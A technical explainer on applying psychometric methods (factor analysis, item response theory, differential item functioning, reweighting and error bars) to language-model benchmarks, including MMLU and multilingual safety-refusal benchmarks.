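Chance errors in category scores lower the correlation between them. If two categories measure exactly the same ability but each has a reliability of 0.8, their scores will correlate at about 0.8, because the true correlation of 1 is multiplied by √(0.8 × 0.8). Dividing the observed correlation by this square root gives an estimate of the true one. Without this correction, a benchmark with few items per category can appear to measure several abilities when it measures only one.

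The correlation between domains also depends on which models are tested. Suppose a model's ability in each domain is the sum of a general ability and a smaller part specific to that domain. If general ability has a standard deviation of 1 logit and each specific part has one of 0.19, the abilities in two domains correlate at 1 / (1 + 0.19²), or 0.965. Among models with more similar general abilities, with a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.036), or about 0.71. Two domains can therefore look interchangeable across a wide range of models but still rank the few that a buyer is considering differently.

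### How factor analysis works

With more than a few categories, a list of pairwise correlations becomes hard to read. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would produce all the correlations. Each category has a loading on each factor, which describes how strongly the two are related. A negative loading means that models high on the factor tend to score low in the category.

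Suppose a benchmark covers law, history, physics and chemistry. Law correlates with history at 0.8, and physics with chemistry at 0.8. The number of factors then depends on how strongly the two humanities subjects correlate with the two sciences. The table gives the eigenvalues (sizes) of the first two factors, in units where each category contributes 1 and the total is 4.

| Correlation between humanities and sciences | First factor | Second factor | Ratio |
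|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2 |

In the first row, one factor accounts for 80% of the variation, so a single overall score would describe most models well. In the second row, the largest factor accounts for 60% and the next for 30%, so a single score would hide a difference between models that are good at humanities and models that are good at science.

Researchers can use several rules to decide how many factors to keep, and the rules can give different numbers. One compares the eigenvalues with those from random data of the same size, and another measures how well the factors reproduce the observed correlations. Researchers also name the factors based on their own interpretation of the categories that load on them.

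### Science and other subjects on MMLU

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* tests whether MMLU's STEM (science, technology, engineering and math) items measure a different ability from the rest. The MMLU developers' own grouping of the 57 subjects puts 3,153 items in STEM and 10,889 outside it. The researchers fitted an IRT model that gives each language model a separate ability for each group, and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between the two abilities. A separate calculation from scores on equally long halves, corrected for reliability, gave 0.977.

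Both figures are reliably below 1, but the difference has little effect on most predictions. The researchers hid 5% of the answers and compared predictions based on one ability per model with predictions based on two. Using two abilities improved the predictions by far more than chance would explain (z = 8.2), but spread over about 704,000 hidden answers, the improvement multiplies the probability given to the typical answer by only about 1.0003. For 83.5% of the models, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. A few models tuned for reasoning, including Qwen2-72B with a gap of 0.88, were much stronger in STEM.

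Even when two abilities are highly correlated, selecting only the best models on one can miss some of the best on the other. If abilities follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.965, about 22% of the top 5% on one ability fall outside the top 5% on the other. For actual scores, the preprint reports that 11 of the top 50 models on MMLU overall (22%) are not among the top 50 in STEM.

Much of this displacement would occur even if no model had a special ability in STEM. Ranking the models on 3,153 items drawn at random from the whole benchmark displaces 14.4% of the top 50, because a shorter test is noisier. Ranking them on a random block of 19 subjects, the number in STEM, displaces 22.4%. So a buyer who needs only STEM would miss some of the best STEM models by choosing on overall score, but a buyer who needed any other 19 subjects would typically miss about as many.

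The preprint goes further and argues that the overall score favors retrieving facts over reasoning. Its evidence comes from nine features of the question text, such as sentence complexity, word rarity and name density, which together explain only 3.57% of the variation in item difficulty. A text-encoding model that processes both the question and the answer options predicts about 13%, as does the item's subject alone. Neither the nine features nor the text-encoding model can predict most of what makes an MMLU item hard for these models.

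The researchers also tested whether the features relate to difficulty differently in STEM. The result depends on whether the analysis treats items as independent or accounts for their grouping by subject.

| Result | Items treated as independent | Items grouped by subject |
|---|---|---|
| All nine features tested together | p = 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | p = 0.060 |
| Features whose effect clearly differs | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

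The only remaining feature, the density of names, is associated with greater difficulty in STEM but almost unrelated to difficulty elsewhere. This is too little evidence to establish that one group of subjects measures reasoning and the other retrieval. The two-ability result is stronger evidence, although two arbitrary groups of subjects would probably also correlate slightly below 1, since every subject requires some specific knowledge.

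### Three safety factors and one

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether safety is a single ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimated each model's ability on each of eight safety benchmarks, then applied factor analysis to the estimates. This analysis included only the 134 of its 192 models that had a valid score on every retained item. The researchers chose three factors, which together explained 77% of the variation, compared with 69% for two and 47% for one.

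| Factor | Benchmarks | How they score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Similarity to reference answers; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching fixed phrases |

The first factor can be explained by how readily models refuse requests. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on the first two benchmarks and lower on the third, so averaging all three cancels much of what they measure.

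The other two factors are less certain. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by matching phrases, so their correlation may come partly from whether a model's refusals happen to use the phrases on the list. No scoring method in the table appears under more than one factor, so the correlations alone can't separate the effect of scoring method from the factor itself. The researchers say they can't clearly decide between two and three dimensions, because different criteria favor different numbers. They consider it well established only that there are at least two.

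In the preprint *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead report a single dominant factor. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, to test 16 models at up to four levels of output randomness, giving 61 configurations. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, and they concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, just above their cutoff of 3, and they call this result borderline.

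These findings conflict less than they seem to. MultiJail contains only requests that its developers considered harmful, so a model does well on it by refusing. It has no harmless requests that would lower a model's score for refusing too much, and no factual questions that would test truthfulness. If MultiJail measures only the refusal strictness found in the larger set, we would expect it to have one dominant factor.

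These results still conflict somewhat, because AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer also test refusal of harmful requests but load on different factors from HarmBench. Differences in scoring could explain this, since Zhang and colleagues used one judge for all their responses. Their choice of models may also have strengthened the single factor they found. Four configurations of one model are nearly copies of each other, and unsafe rates in the Grok family reached 28.1%, compared with at most 11.8% in any other family. A large gap between one family and the rest appears in every category of harm and so raises all the correlations.

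Random variation in responses can instead hide a single factor. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with only one underlying ability. When each simulated model answered each request once, the first component accounted for 24% of the variation. With ten answers per request, it accounted for 73%. A developer who runs a factor analysis on single answers to individual items could easily conclude that the categories are more distinct than they are.

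Fitting an IRT model with one ability doesn't show that one ability is enough. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* fits such a model to each of six safety benchmarks, and the estimated abilities rank the tested models almost exactly as the plain scores do (correlations of at least 0.97). The two rankings would agree even on a benchmark that mixed two unrelated abilities, because the estimate and the score summarize the same responses. A better test is to compare how well IRT models with one and two abilities predict answers left out of the fitting, as the MMLU preprint did.

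### Items that favor one group at equal ability

A category can measure a single ability well overall and still contain items with differential item functioning (DIF), which are easier for one group of models than for another group of equal overall ability. The groups may be model families, such as Llama and Qwen, or the same models answering in different languages.

A difference in raw success rates between model families isn't enough to show differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose 60% of weak models and 90% of strong models answer an item correctly, whatever their family. A family with 20 weak models and 80 strong ones will have a success rate of 84%, while a family with 80 weak models and 20 strong ones will have a rate of 66%. The 18-point gap is entirely due to the first family having more strong models.

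The Mantel–Haenszel test, which test developers have used for decades, removes the effect of differences in overall ability by comparing only models of similar ability. Suppose a developer sorts 200 models from families X and Y into two bands by overall score and counts how many answer one item correctly.

| Ability band | Family X | Family Y |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| High | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

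In the low band, the odds of success are 30 to 20 for X and 20 to 30 for Y, so X's odds are 2.25 times as high. In the high band, the odds are 45 to 5 and 40 to 10, and the ratio is again 2.25. X's lead on the item is 20 percentage points in the low band and 10 in the high band, but it is the same in both on the logit scale.

Real bands rarely agree so exactly, so the test combines them into a common odds ratio. For each band, the developer multiplies X's right answers by Y's wrong ones and divides by the number of models in the band. The sum of these goes on top. The bottom is the same calculation with X's wrong answers and Y's right ones:

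(30 × 30/100 + 45 × 10/100) / (20 × 20/100 + 5 × 40/100) = 13.5 / 6 = 2.25

To check whether chance could explain this, the developer compares X's total with what it would be if family made no difference. X has half the models in each band, so it should have half the right answers, or 25 + 42.5 = 67.5, but it has 75. The variance of that total under chance is about 9.5, which gives a chi-squared statistic of (7.5 − 0.5)² / 9.5, or about 5.1, and a p-value of about 0.02. Developers who test thousands of items will find many with p-values that low by chance, so they have to correct for the number of tests.

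The size of the effect matters as well as its significance. ETS, the American testing company, grades an item's DIF as A (negligible), B (moderate) or C (large), with cutoffs of about 0.43 and 0.64 logits. This item's odds ratio of 2.25 is 0.81 logits, which is large enough for a C. But a C also requires the effect to be reliably above 0.43 logits, and with only 200 models it isn't, so the item gets a B.

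The test can miss opposite effects because they cancel. If an item favored X among weak models and Y among strong ones, the common odds ratio could be close to 1. Logistic regression can detect such cases by letting the effect of family vary with ability.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* applies the test to model families, comparing each with 319 Llama models across ten ability bands. It grades 42.9% of MMLU items B or C for Mixtral models, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. For all three families, the share is about 7 percentage points higher among STEM items. These figures may overstate how many items behave differently for truly separate models, because the test counts near-copies of one model as independent evidence.

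The matching could also explain the excess in STEM. The test matches models on overall ability, and more than three quarters of MMLU's items are outside STEM. If a model family is slightly better at STEM than other models with the same overall score, many STEM items will favor it slightly, even though no single item is flawed.

### Anchor items and the problem of choosing them

DIF is always relative to a set of items assumed to be free of it. Suppose family X does better than family Y by 1 logit on three items and by 2 logits on a fourth. X could be 1 logit more able, with the fourth item favoring it by another logit, or 2 logits more able, with the first three items each favoring Y by 1 logit. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and more data on these four items would not show which is right.

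Developers settle this by choosing anchor items, which they assume behave alike for all groups, and using them to fix a common scale. If the first three items are the anchors, the first explanation follows. But to choose the anchors, developers must already know which items are free of DIF, and finding that out requires anchors.

A common way around this is purification. The developer estimates DIF using all the items, removes those with the most DIF, and repeats the estimate with the rest. This works if most items are unbiased, or if their biases go in both directions and roughly cancel. It fails if many items favor the same group, because the baseline used to judge each item then favors that group too.

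Traditional purification left Zhang and colleagues with no usable anchors across ten languages, so they chose the 40 requests whose estimated parameters differed least between English and the other languages. They then tested this method on simulated data in which they knew which requests had DIF. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF and so should not have been chosen.

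| Requests with DIF | DIF in both directions | DIF all in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

When half the requests had DIF in one direction, the method did worse than choosing anchors at random, which would have given about 50%. In a more realistic simulation, with 59% of the shifts in one direction, the figure was 27%. But Zhang and colleagues took the sizes of those shifts from estimates that relied on their anchors, and they acknowledge that the simulation can't fully validate the method.

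Translated benchmarks could plausibly have a uniform bias. If most translations made requests slightly vaguer, for example, that vagueness would become the baseline for all the estimates, and the few accurate translations would appear unusual. Anchors chosen for independent reasons, such as items that several bilingual reviewers have checked, would at least add information from outside the response table.

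### Near ties between model families

DIF in individual items can largely cancel out in a total score. This may be why overall rankings changed little when Zheng and Yang rescored models on the half of each benchmark's items with the least DIF between five model families. To find those items, they adjusted for up to 128 dimensions of ability, estimated without using the family labels. They measured each item's remaining DIF as the gap between the family it favored most and the family it favored least, and purified the selection in three rounds.

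The results were very different for pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other. The table compares their reversals on low-DIF items with the median for 1,000 random subsets of the same length and mix of subjects and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Low-DIF items | Random subsets | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
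| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

If the order on the full benchmark were unrelated to the order on low-DIF items, half the pairs would reverse. MMLU-Pro comes close to half, but it has only 308 near-tied pairs. In the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF items did.

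Pairs of models from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than on random subsets, so selecting low-DIF items must change the test in some way besides removing differences between families. The increase was 6.7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families. The excess was still 14 to 24 points when Zheng and Yang compared the low-DIF items with subsets that were equally good at separating models, so weaker separation doesn't fully explain it.

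The effect depends partly on how the researchers adjust for ability. With a more direct statistical model, the excess ranged from 7.5 to 23.1 points in the same four benchmarks. No model family gained consistently across benchmarks from the change of items, which suggests that current tests don't generally favor one developer's models.

The item effects are at least partly real. When Zheng and Yang estimated them separately in two sets of models with no developer in common, between 31.5% and 38.5% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one set were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. WinoGrande showed this agreement too, but its near ties reversed no more than usual, so stable DIF doesn't always affect the ranking.

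### Items that change when translated

Translation can also test whether items keep their meaning, because the same models answer what should be the same questions. In the preprint *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models, all under 20 billion parameters, on two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 math problems in each of 11 languages, and the subset of Global MMLU they used has 400 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages.

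The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. Comparing other items with these anchors accounts for a language being harder overall, so an item shows DIF only if it is harder or easier than the language's overall difficulty would explain. On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested Global MMLU items shifted significantly relative to English. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%.

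The average shifts were large, at 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. Difficulty was still the most stable property of the items. Discrimination agreed much less between languages, and difficulty agreed better for science and medicine than for subjects such as the humanities. A developer who balances law and physics items in English and then translates them can't assume they will stay balanced, since the law items may shift more.

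Some of the apparent DIF on Global MMLU could come from guessing, which the one-parameter IRT model used to test for DIF ignores. Suppose a model answers an easy four-option item correctly 90% of the time in English and a hard one 40% of the time. If translation makes both items exactly 3 logits harder, its success rates fall to about 43% and 26%, since guessing keeps them from going below 25%. Converted directly to logits, those drops are 2.5 and 0.6, so translation seems to have made the easy item much harder than it made the hard one, although the true change was the same. This would affect Swahili most if the models were often close to guessing in it. Guessing can't explain the shifts on MGSM, where models have to produce a number.

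### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model may give more unsafe responses in Swahili for several reasons, which a single attack success rate combines. The model may have weaker safeguards in that language, all requests may be harder to handle in it, or the translation may have changed particular requests. Zhang and colleagues separate these by extending the two-parameter IRT model:

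P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

Here α is the discrimination of the request. The table describes the other terms, with invented values for one model and one request in Swahili.

| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's overall safety | 1.0 |
| δ | The model's own change in safety in this language | −0.2 |
| β | The difficulty of the request in English | −1.0 |
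| γ | The added difficulty of the language for every request | 0.3 |
| τ | The added difficulty of this request in this language | 0.8 |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. The difference is 1.0 − (−1.0), or 2, so with α = 1 the model's chance of a safe response is 88%. In Swahili the difference is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, and the chance is 67%. Of the total drop of 1.3 logits, 0.8 comes from τ, which is the DIF of this request. To fix that part, a developer would check the translation rather than retrain the model.

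The responses alone don't determine γ and τ, because adding 0.5 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from τ for every Swahili request leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues resolve this by assuming that τ is nearly zero for their 40 anchors and small for most other requests. Their results therefore depend on the anchors that the simulations tested.

The raw unsafe rate was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations, which contradicts the common expectation that models are always less safe in languages with little training data. The 22 included all 16 Grok configurations, which averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the requests seems to explain little of the Grok models' lower rates in other languages. An audit found signs of it in only 2.2% of responses, and correcting for it changed the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point.

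Estimates for individual requests are less reliable than these broad patterns. Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference instead of English. The resulting lists of the 100 largest τ values shared about 55 entries on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but whether a particular translation is flagged as unusual still often depends on the reference language. Including τ clearly improved predictions for held-out responses from models already in the data. For a model family left out entirely, however, the IRT model predicted less well than the rate at which other models had responded safely to the same request in the same language.

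### When DIF reflects a real difference in ability

The main objection to removing items with DIF is that the difference may be something the benchmark should measure. If a developer trains its models on contract law, they will do better on contract items than other models with the same overall score, so those items will show DIF. The items aren't unfair, though, and removing them would hide a real strength that a law firm would want to know about.

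Whether such a strength counts as DIF depends on which ability the researcher holds equal. The contract items show DIF if the models are matched on overall score, but it should disappear if they are matched on ability in contract law. Zheng and Yang's adjustment for many dimensions makes their results less vulnerable to this objection, though they accept that it may not remove every difference in capability. With enough dimensions, the adjustment can also go too far, because it may count a quirk shared by one model family as an ability.

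A statistical test can find an unusual item but can't explain it, so someone has to investigate the cause. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate the translations of 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six of the most extreme requests were severely mistranslated. In one, a request about stealing a car had become a request about warming one. Those items need correcting regardless of their effect on the ranking.

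The native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. These items are reasonable to keep in a test of whether safeguards work on requests about the United States in any language, but they are poor choices for a test of how safe a model is for users in Thailand.

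Researchers can't always find the cause of DIF. Zheng and Yang had two language models label 250 pairs of high-DIF and ordinary items for ten broad content features, without telling the models which items had high DIF. None of the features, such as whether the item involved space or time, reliably distinguished the two groups. The cause could be a narrower feature, or something in the training data that isn't visible in the item. The language models may also have missed patterns that human experts would notice.

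Zheng and Yang don't recommend removing unexplained items, and don't claim that the low-DIF half is a better test. A developer can keep the items in the main score and publish the low-DIF ranking beside it. If two models change places between the two rankings, a reader can look at the items that caused the change and decide whether they resemble the work the model will have to do.

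## Correcting a comparison when the benchmark is unbalanced

People have often published scores on a benchmark before an audit shows that its categories differ in difficulty. A reader with the results for each item can still correct many comparisons by reweighting the items, comparing only items of similar difficulty, or fitting a regression. Reweighting requires the fewest assumptions and regression the most.

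### Reweighting the items

Standardization recomputes each category's score as if every category had the same mix of difficulty. In the law and physics example, suppose easy and hard items each get half the weight in both domains. Model A's 78% in law and 42% in physics both become 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30, or 60%. Model B scores 62.5% in both, so the apparent specialization came from the difference in difficulty mix.

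Any other common mix would remove it too, although which model comes out ahead still depends on the mix.

To apply the correction to individual items, the reader gives each item in a cell the weight

weight = number of items the cell should have / number of items it has

Suppose law has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones but should have 50 of each. Each easy item gets a weight of 50/80, or 0.625, and each hard item gets a weight of 50/20, or 2.5. If A answers 72 easy items and 6 hard ones correctly, its weighted total is 72 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5, or 60 out of 100. Zheng and Yang used the same formula, with the full benchmark's mix as the target.

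Large weights increase the error because a few items then determine much of the score. A rule from survey statistics gives the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative:

effective number of items = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The effective sample size for the 100 law items is 10,000 / 156.25, or 64. If law had 98 easy items and only 2 hard ones, it would be about 8. The rule is approximate because it treats all answers as equally variable. A's answers vary more on hard items than on easy ones, and law has few hard items, so the standard error of A's standardized law score is 5.4 points, compared with 3.9 if law had 50 easy and 50 hard items.

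The cells with the largest weights often have the fewest items, and the usual formula for the standard error is least reliable there. *Position* warns against formulas based on the central limit theorem when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. If a model answers all ten items in a cell correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true success rate of 75% would get all ten right about 6% of the time.

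Standardization also assumes that a difficulty band means the same thing in every category. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of a statistical guide, describes a case where it doesn't. NIST used the answers of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Chemistry questions were harder than physics or biology questions, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Reweighting the three subjects to the same mix of those labels would probably leave chemistry harder.

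### Comparing only similar items

If items have numerical difficulties instead of bands, a reader can match them across domains. For example, the reader can pair each law item with an unused physics item whose difficulty is within 0.2 logits, drop any item without a partner, and compare a model's law and physics scores on the remaining items.

Matching can discard many of the items. In the law and physics example, with 100 items in each domain, it produces 20 easy pairs and 20 hard ones, leaving 120 of the 200 items unused. Standardization uses all 200 and gives the same scores on average.

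Matching discards even more items when the categories barely overlap in difficulty. Suppose law items are spread evenly from −3 to 0 logits and physics items from −0.5 to 3. They overlap only between −0.5 and 0, a range that contains a sixth of the law items and a seventh of the physics items. The matched comparison is fair, but it applies only to the hardest law items and the easiest physics items. If two models differ mainly on hard physics, it won't show the difference.

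Errors in the difficulty estimates can also leave matched items unequal in true difficulty. Suppose the average difficulty is −1 in law and 1 in physics, and 80% of the variance in the estimates within each domain is real. A law item with an estimate of 0 is unusually hard for law, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The average true difficulty of such items is −1 + 0.8 × 1, or −0.2. For physics items with the same estimate, it is 0.2. The matched items still differ by 0.4 logits on average, which can change a model's score by up to 10 points. Shrinking each estimate toward the average of its own category before matching reduces this bias.

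### Fitting a regression

A regression can estimate all the cells together, but it has to assume a formula for how the effects combine. For right and wrong answers, researchers often use a logistic mixed model:

log-odds of success = intercept + model + category + (model × category) + item

With model A and law as the reference, the intercept is A's log-odds on a typical law item. The model term is B's difference from A in law, and the category term is physics's difference from law for A. The interaction, written model × category, is how much B's advantage over A changes from law to physics, so it measures specialization.

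The item term shifts the log-odds of success on one item by the same amount for every language model. It is a random effect, so the regression treats the item effects as draws from a bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's spread. If the regression estimated each item's effect freely, these effects could absorb the whole difference between law and physics, because every item belongs to only one domain. Even with random effects, the category term combines how hard the physics items are with how good the models are at physics, and the answers alone can't separate the two.

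The table shows an output for the law and physics example, first without difficulty terms and then with them. It leaves out the item effects so that readers can check the numbers by hand.

| Term | Without difficulty | With difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1.27 | 2.20 |
| Model B | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| Physics | −1.59 | 0 |
| B × physics | 0.67 | 0 |
| Hard | not included | −3.04 |
| B × hard | not included | 1.46 |

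In the middle column, the intercept of 1.27 corresponds to A's 78% success rate in law. B's log-odds in physics are the sum of all four terms, 0.08, or a success rate of 52%. The interaction of 0.67 means that B's odds relative to A's are about twice as high in physics as in law (e^0.67 ≈ 2), which looks like a specialization. With difficulty included, this interaction is zero. It had appeared because B's success falls less than A's on hard items in either domain, as the 1.46 in the last row shows.

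Adding item effects to the first regression wouldn't remove the false specialization, because an item effect changes A's and B's log-odds equally. Item effects do account for ceilings and floors if every item separates the models equally sharply. When the models respond differently to difficulty, the regression also needs an interaction between model and difficulty.

The same approach works for other properties that are unevenly spread across categories. Luo and colleagues gave each model its own effect for each correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". In one version, these effects were the same in every task, and in another they could vary across 123 groups defined by task and answer.

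Log-odds are easier to interpret when converted to percentages. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) fits a regression with effects for model and task and a random effect for species. The intercept is −1.059, so Claude Sonnet 4 would have about a 26% chance of assigning a typical species to the right category of extinction risk. The odds of a correct answer are about 180 times as high for taxonomic classification, which is a chance of about 98%, and 2.39 times as high for identifying threats, which is a chance of 45%.

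These percentages are for a species with an average effect, and the average over all species can differ. If the log-odds of success on a typical item are 2 and the item effects have a standard deviation of 2, a model has an 88% chance of success on the typical item but averages about 77% across all items. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) accounts for this by simulating random effects, converting each result to a probability, and then averaging the probabilities.

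### A hierarchical example from the UK AI Security Institute

A hierarchical regression treats categories, as well as items, as draws from a common distribution. It pulls each category's estimate toward the overall average, most strongly for categories with few items. This is called partial pooling. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such regressions, with examples from models current at the time.

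In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Its estimated success rates are 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning. A plain average over all the items is about 78%, while the hierarchical estimate is about 66%, midway between the two domains. They describe the plain average as an overestimate, but it would be more accurate to say that it estimates a different quantity, because it gives reasoning 84% of the weight. Weighting the two domains equally would produce the same midpoint without a hierarchical regression.

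The regression matters more for the uncertainty of the overall score. If a reader cares only about these two domains, the midpoint has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the two domains represent many others, the error is far larger, because two domains 37 points apart give a poor estimate of the average across domains. NIST makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of items) and generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar items).

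The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark (95% interval of 47% to 53%, against 34% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and on BoolQ, a reading benchmark (80% to 83%, against 75% to 78%). Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the lead is smaller on BoolQ. The midpoints of the intervals support this in both percentage points (5 on BoolQ against 13 on DS-1000) and logits (about 0.30 against 0.53).

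Their test for equal performance is less convincing. They consider two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With few items, both intervals can be wide enough for this to happen even when the models differ greatly. A better test would calculate an interval for the difference and check whether it excludes every difference large enough to matter. The regression in this example also has no item term, so it doesn't use the fact that both models answered the same items.

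Partial pooling is most useful in small cells, but the result there depends heavily on the assumed variation between categories. Suppose a model answers half of the 20 items in a cell correctly. If the assumed standard deviation between categories is 1 logit, about 83% of the estimate comes from the cell's own data. At 0.1 logits, only about 5% does. The priors in the HiBayES example favor small differences between domains. That had little effect with thousands of items, but a developer with small cells should check whether the conclusions hold under a wider prior.

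The third example includes difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents at three levels of difficulty. They fitted terms for model, difficulty, reasoning effort and individual task. Ten attempts at every task would give 1,650 results per model at each level of effort, but GPT-4.5-preview had only 789. If its missing results were mostly from hard tasks, a plain average would overstate its performance. The task and difficulty terms can correct for this, unless results are missing for reasons related to how the model would have done.

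A regression can be simpler if it only compares overall performance. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares six Gemini models using random effects for nine subtests and 428 items. A regression with only those terms accounts for differences in subtest difficulty, but it needs an interaction between model and subtest to show which subtests each model improved on.

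### Errors for shared and related items

A corrected comparison still needs a margin of error. When two models answer the same items, the reader should calculate the difference on each item and then the standard error of those differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an equivalent formula that uses the two models' standard errors and the correlation r between their item scores:

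SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 4 points and their correlation r is 0.5, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 4 points, compared with 5.7 if the models had answered different items. A profile comparison has a larger error because it subtracts a lead in one domain from a lead in another. If each lead has a standard error of 4 points, the difference between the leads has a standard error of 5.7 points, so they must differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

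Reweighting increases these errors further. With 100 items per domain, B's standardized lead of 2.5 points in law has a standard error of about 8 points if the two models' answers are independent within each difficulty band. Standardization removes the bias in this comparison, but the benchmark is too small to show which model is better.

Related items, such as several questions about one passage, make the usual standard error too small. Clustered standard errors correct this by accounting for how results vary together within each group. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, where many questions share a passage, 1.88 times on MGSM, where the same problem appears in several languages, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

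*Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* has 2,400 items, with four questions about each scenario. If results on questions about the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,400 items give about as much statistical precision as 960 independent ones.

A regression can also account for clusters by including a random effect for each passage. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that this gives every pair of questions on a passage the same covariance, whereas Miller's formula still works if questions are more repetitive on some passages than on others. A passage effect common to both models cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If A's lead varies between passages, the regression needs a separate passage effect for each model.

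A reader who wants to know which model would lead on subjects outside the benchmark needs to account for clustering by subject, while one who cares only about the benchmark's own subjects can treat them as fixed and ignore it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) clusters the items of MMLU-Pro by its 14 subjects and compares nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten. Clustering multiplied the number of items needed by 1.88 for the median pair. For one pair, it multiplied the number by 31.5 because the gap between the models came mainly from particular subjects, so about 12,000 items were only as informative as about 380.

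Fourteen clusters are also too few for the usual correction to be reliable. *GYROval* (2026) cites a standard minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't replace adding more questions. Miller shows that if success rates on the questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and even unlimited answers reduce it by only two thirds. The benefit also varies by category. NIST found that models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Answers to the same question varied more in the fallacies task, so repeated answers would help more there. The penguin task would benefit more from new questions because its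 results differed more between questions.

Comparing many models in many categories also produces false positives. Twelve models form 66 pairs, which makes 660 comparisons across ten domains. If the models were all equally good, about 33 of these would still be significant at the 5% level. The software library *evalci* (2026) runs every pairwise comparison, within each category if the user wants, and adjusts the p-values for the total number of comparisons. It can also resample whole clusters to estimate errors.

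### English and Indian-language items

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* reports 62% accuracy on English items and 48% on unmatched items in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, but does not attribute the gap to language.

The researchers mainly asked how often a model abandons a right answer when the prompt attributes a wrong one to some source. Models may do this more readily on harder items, so a difference in difficulty could look like a difference between languages. The researchers counted only items that a model had answered correctly without the misleading prompt, and sorted these by how many of the other three models had also been right. An item was easy if all three had answered it correctly and hard if none had.

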